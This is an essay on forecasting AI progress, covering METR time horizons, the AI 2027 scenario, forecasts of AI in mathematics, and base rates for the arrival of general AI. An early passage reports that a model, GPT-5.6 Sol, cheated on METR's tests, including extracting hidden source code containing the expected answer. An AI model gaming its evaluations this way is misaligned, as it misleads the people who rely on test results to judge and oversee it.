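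The individual measurements are much less precise than the trend line fitted to them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's task-length estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

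Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures, and the highest and lowest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

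### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Some forecasters extend many trends at once and write down the resulting story. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of what he expected to follow from GPT-3. He correctly predicted widespread AI assistants, training runs costing $100 million, and systems that work through problems in many steps. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already played it well in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has happened much less than he feared.

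The scenario gave few probabilities, so nobody can score it properly, and it became famous because it turned out well. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Lifland, Alexander and others, is a fairer test because readers were already following his forecasts before the results were known. It depicts AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence following within the year.

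| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | No measured model above 1.5 hours |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The first two comparisons come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion that began when GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve and doubted that any model that year would reach eight times that length. None did in 2025, but a model reached more than seven times that length the following spring.

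The authors, now at the AI Futures Project, have compared the scenario with events, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the milestone predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would come between May 2027 and January 2028.

Other graders reach very different results by choosing other measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up AI research and finds, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that events are several months ahead of the scenario. The investor and author Ramez Naam looks at the work AI does inside companies and finds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

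The 2027 date comes from the single course of events the authors thought most likely. Their medians were later, although critics often treat 2027 as their best estimate. A forecaster can consider one date the most likely and still think general AI will probably arrive later. Lifland's median was 2031 when the scenario came out, and 2033 three months later.

### Test tasks and real work

Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

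Nathan Witkin had already criticised the tests in *Against the METR graph*, pointing out that a computer scores every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and few penalise mistakes. He also thinks the scale is based on the working times of too small and unrepresentative a sample of people. METR concedes much of this. Its researchers have found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer.

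Tests of judgement support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, though the best was borderline. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

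A forecaster needs to know whether this gap is stable. If real tasks always lag by a factor of 33, or five doublings, the forecast moves back by 18 months at the recent pace and by about three years at the seven-month pace. If the gap keeps growing, the trend on tests is a poor guide to real work, whatever delay the forecaster adds. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extended trends implied.

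OpenAI's own figures suggest a more hopeful reading of the trend. In *Research acceleration*, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The October models therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March models did on tasks half as long, so the task length at which models succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, even on real work. The 80% horizon is short because models also fail at many brief tasks, probably for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context. A forecast of when AI can do useful research with people checking it should probably follow the faster growth in task length at lower success rates, while a forecast of when AI can replace those people should follow the slower growth of the 80% horizon.

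### A trend that broke, and what could break this one

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The largest run in its data was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. Extending the trend to May 2020, when GPT-3 came out, gives a training run more than 500 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing.

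The early growth probably came largely from developers moving from a couple of graphics cards to whole data centres, which they could do only once. Later estimates of the doubling time range from six to ten months.

The error misled sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Some sceptics reasoned that at OpenAI's rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, that nobody would pay this, and that an AI winter would follow. They were right that the trend could not last, but progress continued without a trillion-dollar run because computing power grew more slowly than they assumed and each increase brought larger gains than the first scaling laws had implied.

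Today's trends also depend on inputs that cannot grow at the same rate forever. If the cost of a $1 billion training run tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over six years. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly replaced this text with practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, which may be one reason models do better on automatically scored tests than on real work.

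Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended a trend of task length doubling every 170 days and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% success in about four years. It expressed little confidence in this projection, partly because growth in computing would probably start to slow towards the end of that period, and partly because progress might speed up as AI became more general.

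Alexander thinks even a financial crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres cheaply and continue the work. A reader objected that investment in chip factories would also stop, so the computing power added each year would stay roughly constant instead of growing. This objection seems stronger than Alexander's argument, because an exponential trend requires those yearly additions to keep growing.

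### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, accepts that AI is improving quickly but has argued for much later dates. In 2025 he expected AI to become able to do all remote work around 2045. His first reason is that the past decade's progress relied on enormous increases in computing power, which cannot continue at that rate much beyond 2030. He also thinks current tests measure what is easy for machines. AI systems learned to reason quickly, but keeping a long project on course, dealing with people and coping with unfamiliar situations may take far more computing power than the tests suggest. Finally, he doubts that automated researchers could quickly solve the remaining problems by themselves, because research also needs experiments, hardware and experience from using AI across the economy.

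The results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI fit his second reason well, but recent evidence fits the third less well. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck. However, it studied only one company, and Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

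The models used by supporters of short timelines are similarly uncertain. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. METR's author points out that there is little data on one input, how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes, and that changing it can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050. That 22-year range is wider than the 12-year gap between Erdil's date and Lifland's.

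## Forecasts of AI in mathematics from 2022 to 2026

Forecasts about AI in mathematics are easier to judge than forecasts about task length or general AI, because a proof is either valid or not and several groups recorded when they expected AI to reach particular results. Nearly all of these groups expected the hardest results much later than they came.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, looked for a disagreement that events would settle within a few years, and chose AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave a probability of less than 8% to an AI winning gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest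 problem in any of those contests.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Christiano confirmed that he had lost. His forecast about the hardest problem did better, since the 2025 models all failed problem 6, as Planned Obsolescence notes. A Google system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rules counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The system failed problem 3.

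If the two forecasts are taken as 8% and 16%, Christiano's Brier score on the gold medal is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought a gold medal unlikely and scored worse than the 0.25 that a person who always says 50% would have scored. One reader of the bet believed most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. The AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 8.6%, and its superforecasters gave 2.3%.

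Christiano also stated in advance how much losing the bet should change people's minds. Yudkowsky had given an AI win twice the probability that Christiano had, so a listener who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky would have grown by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A reader objected that doubling was far too strong, and Christiano largely agreed. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet was mostly a test of quick guesses.

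He also expected that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. Few forecasters say in advance how much a result would change their forecasts, and doing so makes a miss harder to explain away.

### When researchers expected a famous problem to fall

AI Impacts also asked researchers about problems that, unlike Olympiad problems, nobody had solved. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents in October 2023 expected AI to be able to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 22 years and solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median date for such a problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

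The date had therefore moved about four years later, while the same surveys' date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, to 2042. These answers conflict, because a machine that can do every task better than people can also solve famous problems, so the HLMI date should not be 12 years before the date for solving them. The answers came partly from different people, but the conflict is further evidence that many respondents had no worked-out view of the future.

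The LEAP panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median forecast was December 2035.

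| Forecasters | AI solves a famous open problem |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | About 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Metaculus users, question opened October 2024 | December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel | 7% by December 2027 |

AI solved one in September 2026. The researchers of December 2024 had expected to wait about 30 years, and the wait was 21 months.

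### What AI had solved by December 2026

In 2025 there was little sign of this. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert in the right area could have found any one of these results in a few months.

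The larger results came within five months of one another:

| 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solves the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial equations can be inverted, using Claude |
| 8 September | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems |
| October | OpenAI publishes solutions to hundreds of open problems |
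| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem |

The July result comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the October one from Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's model proved that they can break down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been getting close with the help of AI tools, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI took up the problem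 after hearing that rivals were near a solution. Buckmaster says OpenAI's model followed the same route, and some people accuse the company of using unpublished research, which it denies. A forecaster who talked to specialists in fluid equations might have seen this result coming sooner than one who only watched benchmark scores.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. Anthropic did not expect these methods to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s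 AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came 102 days after Anthropic's report. Even people who had just watched the best available model work on the problem had little idea how near the solution was.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

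1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The third check is the easiest to overlook. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

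Some forecasting questions will stay open despite all this. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays its million-dollar prizes only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Metaculus question requires an AI working independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, so the Riemann proof may never count. A forecaster could score well on that question by correctly predicting that journal publication would be slow.

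### FrontierMath

Forecasters had more evidence with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred original problems. About a quarter are at Olympiad level, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter are research-level questions that take top mathematicians hours or days, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most of the problems are unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. A model submits a short program rather than a proof. The program returns a definite answer, often a whole number, which a computer compares with the correct one. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct.

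| Date | Best FrontierMath score |
|---|---|
| Release, November 2024 | Under 2% |
| December 2024 (o3) | 24% |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | About 25% |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. But accuracy depended on when people answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, a year before the deadline, o3 had already scored higher than the median forecast of those who answered before it was announced.

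Forecasts made later in 2025 did worse. Todd joined the LEAP panel that August and predicted a top score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best models passed 32% a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had expected 90% or more by then. The median member of the public had expected 50% by 2030.

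Todd partly blames the wrong scale, since he added points to low scores when such scores tend to multiply. They can't keep multiplying all the way up, because a score of 60% cannot double. A common remedy is to extend the odds of success instead:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds nearly equal the score when it is low, and they can keep multiplying as it approaches 100%.

Between the release of FrontierMath and August 2025, the best score rose from about 2% to 25%, which multiplied the odds by 16 in nine months. Continuing at that rate gives about 98% for the end of 2026. Adding the same number of points each month, the mistake Todd describes, gives about 67%. His forecast of 32% was far below both. It was much closer to the 27% that results from extending the trend after o3's 24%, when the record rose by one point in eight months. Extrapolating in points rather than odds therefore explains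 only part of his error. Most of it probably came from giving too much weight to this pause, which fits his other admission, that he often split the difference between a slow trend and a fast one. The pause may not have been real, because OpenAI reported o3's score and Epoch AI measured GPT-5's.

There was also a hint that the pause would end. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that later in 2025 the best score on a single run was 29%, but models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, its successors are likely to solve it more reliably. A forecaster who used the 57% figure would have expected well over 32%.

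OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses. This arrangement is a reason to be wary of small differences between companies' scores. It can't explain the overall rise in scores, because models later solved problems that nobody had solved before.

### Who was right

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but one correct forecast is a poor guide to his judgement. In April 2025 he had said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen.

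Optimism about AI in general did not always extend to mathematics. Todd had argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. If the expert panel's 20% by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over the period, it implies about 9% by the same date, so Todd was no more optimistic than the experts on this question, though he usually was. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

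That second reason was sensible in 2025, when AlphaEvolve's discoveries were modest. Each result in 2026 weakened it, but that summer top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved within the year.

### Will other fields follow?

Dwarkesh Patel cites the speed of this progress in mathematics as a major reason he shortened his AI timelines in 2026. He had earlier remarked, in a line Epoch AI quotes, that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

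*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* is more doubtful that success in mathematics would lead to success in everything else, arguing that human intelligence also involves judgement, imagination and bodily experience. Imagination is now the weakest of these reasons, since it is hard to see how a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis without something that serves the same purpose. The ways mathematicians and computers check results provide better reasons for doubt.

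One is that failed attempts cost little when a computer can recognise success. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts works is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

A model can generate many candidate proofs, and a proof checker then finds the valid one. A driverless taxi that completed one journey in a thousand would be useless, as would a radiology program that was right equally rarely, because nobody could tell which of its reports to believe. Automatic checking also helps with training, since developers can reward a model for every correct answer without paying an expert to read it.

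The other is that a proof is finished once it is valid and doesn't need to be deployed, so no hospital has to buy it and no insurer has to cover it. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent public forecasts, had settled five by September 2026. Only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal was correct. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are weak evidence, but the pattern matches the earlier record of Hinton and the car companies.

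Even within mathematics, people still have to understand proofs, and no program can check whether they have. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, although he expected it to satisfy him.

AI research, the field Patel cares about most, falls in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, so researchers can let AI try thousands of ideas on small models. They can't do this with the largest models, where a single test may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The mathematical results therefore support Patel's forecast about AI researchers better than his forecast about every field, since many experts work on questions that have no quick and reliable test.

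## Base rates from earlier inventions and research goals

Patel treats mathematics as a preview of what AI will do in other fields, but a sceptic could choose radiology instead. General AI resembles many earlier inventions and research goals in some way, so a forecast of when it will arrive depends on which ones the forecaster counts as comparable.

### One event, many classes

A case can belong to several groups with different base rates, which creates what philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. If 40% of smokers his age live that long and 75% of marathon runners do, the insurer has two base rates and no obvious way to choose between them. A common rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither group contains the other, and there may be only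 a dozen marathon-running smokers on record.

People often raise the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, if they are to guide what we believe. He proposes that every probability is conditional. A man can have one chance of an outcome given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and both can be correct. This removes the contradiction, but Hájek concedes that the practical problem remains, and an insurer still has to set one premium for the man.

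*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can try different classes and see which give accurate forecasts, and a forecaster of AI benchmarks can do something similar. The first arrival of general AI is a single event, so nobody can test classes on it.

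In arguments about its date, people mostly use four classes: failed predictions of human-level AI, ambitious research goals, sudden jumps in technology, and changes in the growth rate of the world economy. (Economists often prefer earlier inventions with many uses, such as electricity and computers.)

### Failed predictions of human-level AI

Sceptics point out that people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. About a third of these dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. If forecasters in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all predict human-level AI in about twenty years, most of them must be wrong, and they can't be paying much attention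 to what has changed in between. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, not whether the person was an expert. Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

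| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who work on general AI or write about the future have the strongest tendency to predict AI in about twenty years. The tendency is fairly weak among other AI researchers, who placed 27% of their predictions in the 10-to-25-year range, compared with the roughly 15% that would have fallen there if they had spread their nearer dates evenly over 75 years. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse.

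All 15 expired predictions of human-level AI failed, but this is a poor base rate because any prediction that expires before human-level AI exists must fail, and people will stop making such predictions once it exists. Predictions of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the same problem. Armstrong and Sotala chose the hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution is very hard to date, and thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close. They were right for 14 years, until AI proved it in November 2026, but the long run of failures gave no sign of when it would end.

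The early failures are also less uniform than people remember. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, they like to quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. The Life article containing the forecast that Minsky denied making also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and described a robot as able to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

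Some forecasts were as bad as their reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. Of those surveyed, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three-quarters correctly expected it to arrive after 1992, and the largest group's answer, after 2022, has also held up. Armstrong and Sotala's method reduces a survey to its median, so these 67 people would count as one prediction, the same as a single enthusiast.

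Muehlhauser also found that the boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. The collection he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Most of the later forecasts come from two small sources, a close circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. One generation of AI researchers promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, but it is misleading to say that the field has promised it repeatedly.

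In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a criticism of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was criticizing programs that follow rules written by people. If the early forecasts failed because of that method, their failure is weaker evidence about neural networks. But people also made bad forecasts about neural networks, as in Rosenblatt's publicity for the perceptron.

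### Ambitious research goals

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) treats general AI as one of many difficult goals that scientists have set for their fields. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that general AI did not exist yet. He asked what probability this person should give to general AI being developed by 2036.

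Laplace's rule of succession gives the simplest estimate. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, the 64 failed years up to 2020 imply a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is absurd for such a hard project.

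Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*)

It is as if the forecaster had begun with *N* earlier attempts in mind, one of them successful. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance to 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

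because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of success by 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. With a first-year chance of 1/50 it is 1 − 113/129, or about 12%.

Sixty-four years of failure matter less than sceptics tend to assume. If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/300, those failures reduce it by less than a fifth. A forecaster whose estimate is far below 4% must have thought in 1956 that the job would take many centuries.

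The forecast depends mostly on the chance of success assigned to the first year. Under Davidson's rule, a first-year chance of 1/*N* means an even chance of success within *N* − 1 years, so choosing 1/300 implies a median wait of 299 years from 1956. Davidson looked to four reference classes of his own for guidance. The last column applies his rule to each figure.

| Class | First-year chance | General AI by 2036 |
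|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

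He considers the first class the most relevant. It includes 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, but it leaves out the fields that failed, which he tries to allow for in his cautious figure. He considers the mathematical conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. Their rate is also out of date, because it describes how fast human mathematicians solved problems, and in 2026 AI solved hundreds.

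The estimate also depends on the starting date. People have arguably been trying to automate work since about 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a failure lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. If each year instead counts in proportion to its technological progress, which was very slow for most of that time, the whole period before 1956 is equivalent to only about 139 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then 3%.

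### Counting computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort. Davidson also counted growth in the number of researcher-years and in the computing power of the largest training run. For every measure, the result is very close to

chance = *m* / (*h* + *n* + *m*)

Here *h* is the amount that would have given an even chance at the start, *n* is the amount used by 2020, and *m* is the amount still to come by 2036. When these amounts are measured in years, the probability is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), the same 4% as before.

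Davidson converted years into research by assuming that a typical field's total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year, so 299 years correspond to about 18 doublings. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so it had gone through more of those doublings than a typical field would have in the same time. He also assumed that one doubling of researcher-years is equivalent to five doublings of computing power, a figure from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Cotra also used.

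| What the forecaster counts | *h* | *n* | *m* | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Doublings of total researcher-years | 18.2 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8% |
| Tenfold increases in computing, if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million | 27.3 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Tenfold increases in computing, if it costs $100 billion | 27.3 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 12% |

The count of tenfold increases in computing starts from the amount one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020, computing had become 100 billion times cheaper and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on GPT-3. Multiplied together, these give 17.7 tenfold increases. Davidson expected computing to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036.

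His cautious assumption about spending is out of date, since developers have been spending $100 million on training runs for some time. If the largest runs have doubled every six to ten months since GPT-3, they have grown by 2.4 to 4 orders of magnitude. In his cautious case, he assumed growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude over the whole period to 2036.

Davidson's central estimate for the computing method was 15%, because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date, when computers first became powerful enough to match a brain. There have been fewer failures since then, so they lower the estimate less. He averaged over all his methods, allowed a 10% chance that general AI is impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition.

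A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of building general AI would be. Davidson's answer to such objections is that the trials don't have to be real. They are a way to spread probability over the amount of effort needed, and he thinks other reasonable ways would give similar results. This is convincing mathematically, but it doesn't make it easier to choose the chance of success in the first year.

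A more serious limit is that the calculation ignores progress in AI. At the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years and 10 remain, so the 4% has fallen to 10/379, or 2.6%, even though AI went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same six years. The person in isolation knows nothing about that progress, and Davidson says he left out all evidence of how close AI has come. His 8% is therefore a starting point that a forecaster still has to update on that evidence. Suppose she thinks recent progress is five times as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. By Bayes' rule, she should move from 8% to about 30%.

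### Sudden jumps in technology

Some people expect general AI to arrive abruptly, well ahead of any trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) examined how often technologies have made such jumps. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity at 600 has been rising by 2 a year and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

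AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put progress more than a century ahead of a trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for explosives. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, clear jump. This share is an upper bound, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies in less detail, and 12 of them seemed to have had a big jump. If a third of those 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8%.

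Both figures cover long stretches of history, but forecasters usually want to know about the next few years. On average, a trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. That average includes ancient records with long quiet periods, so it may be too low for a modern technology. Still, someone could truthfully quote either 32% or 1% from the same investigation, depending on which conclusion they preferred.

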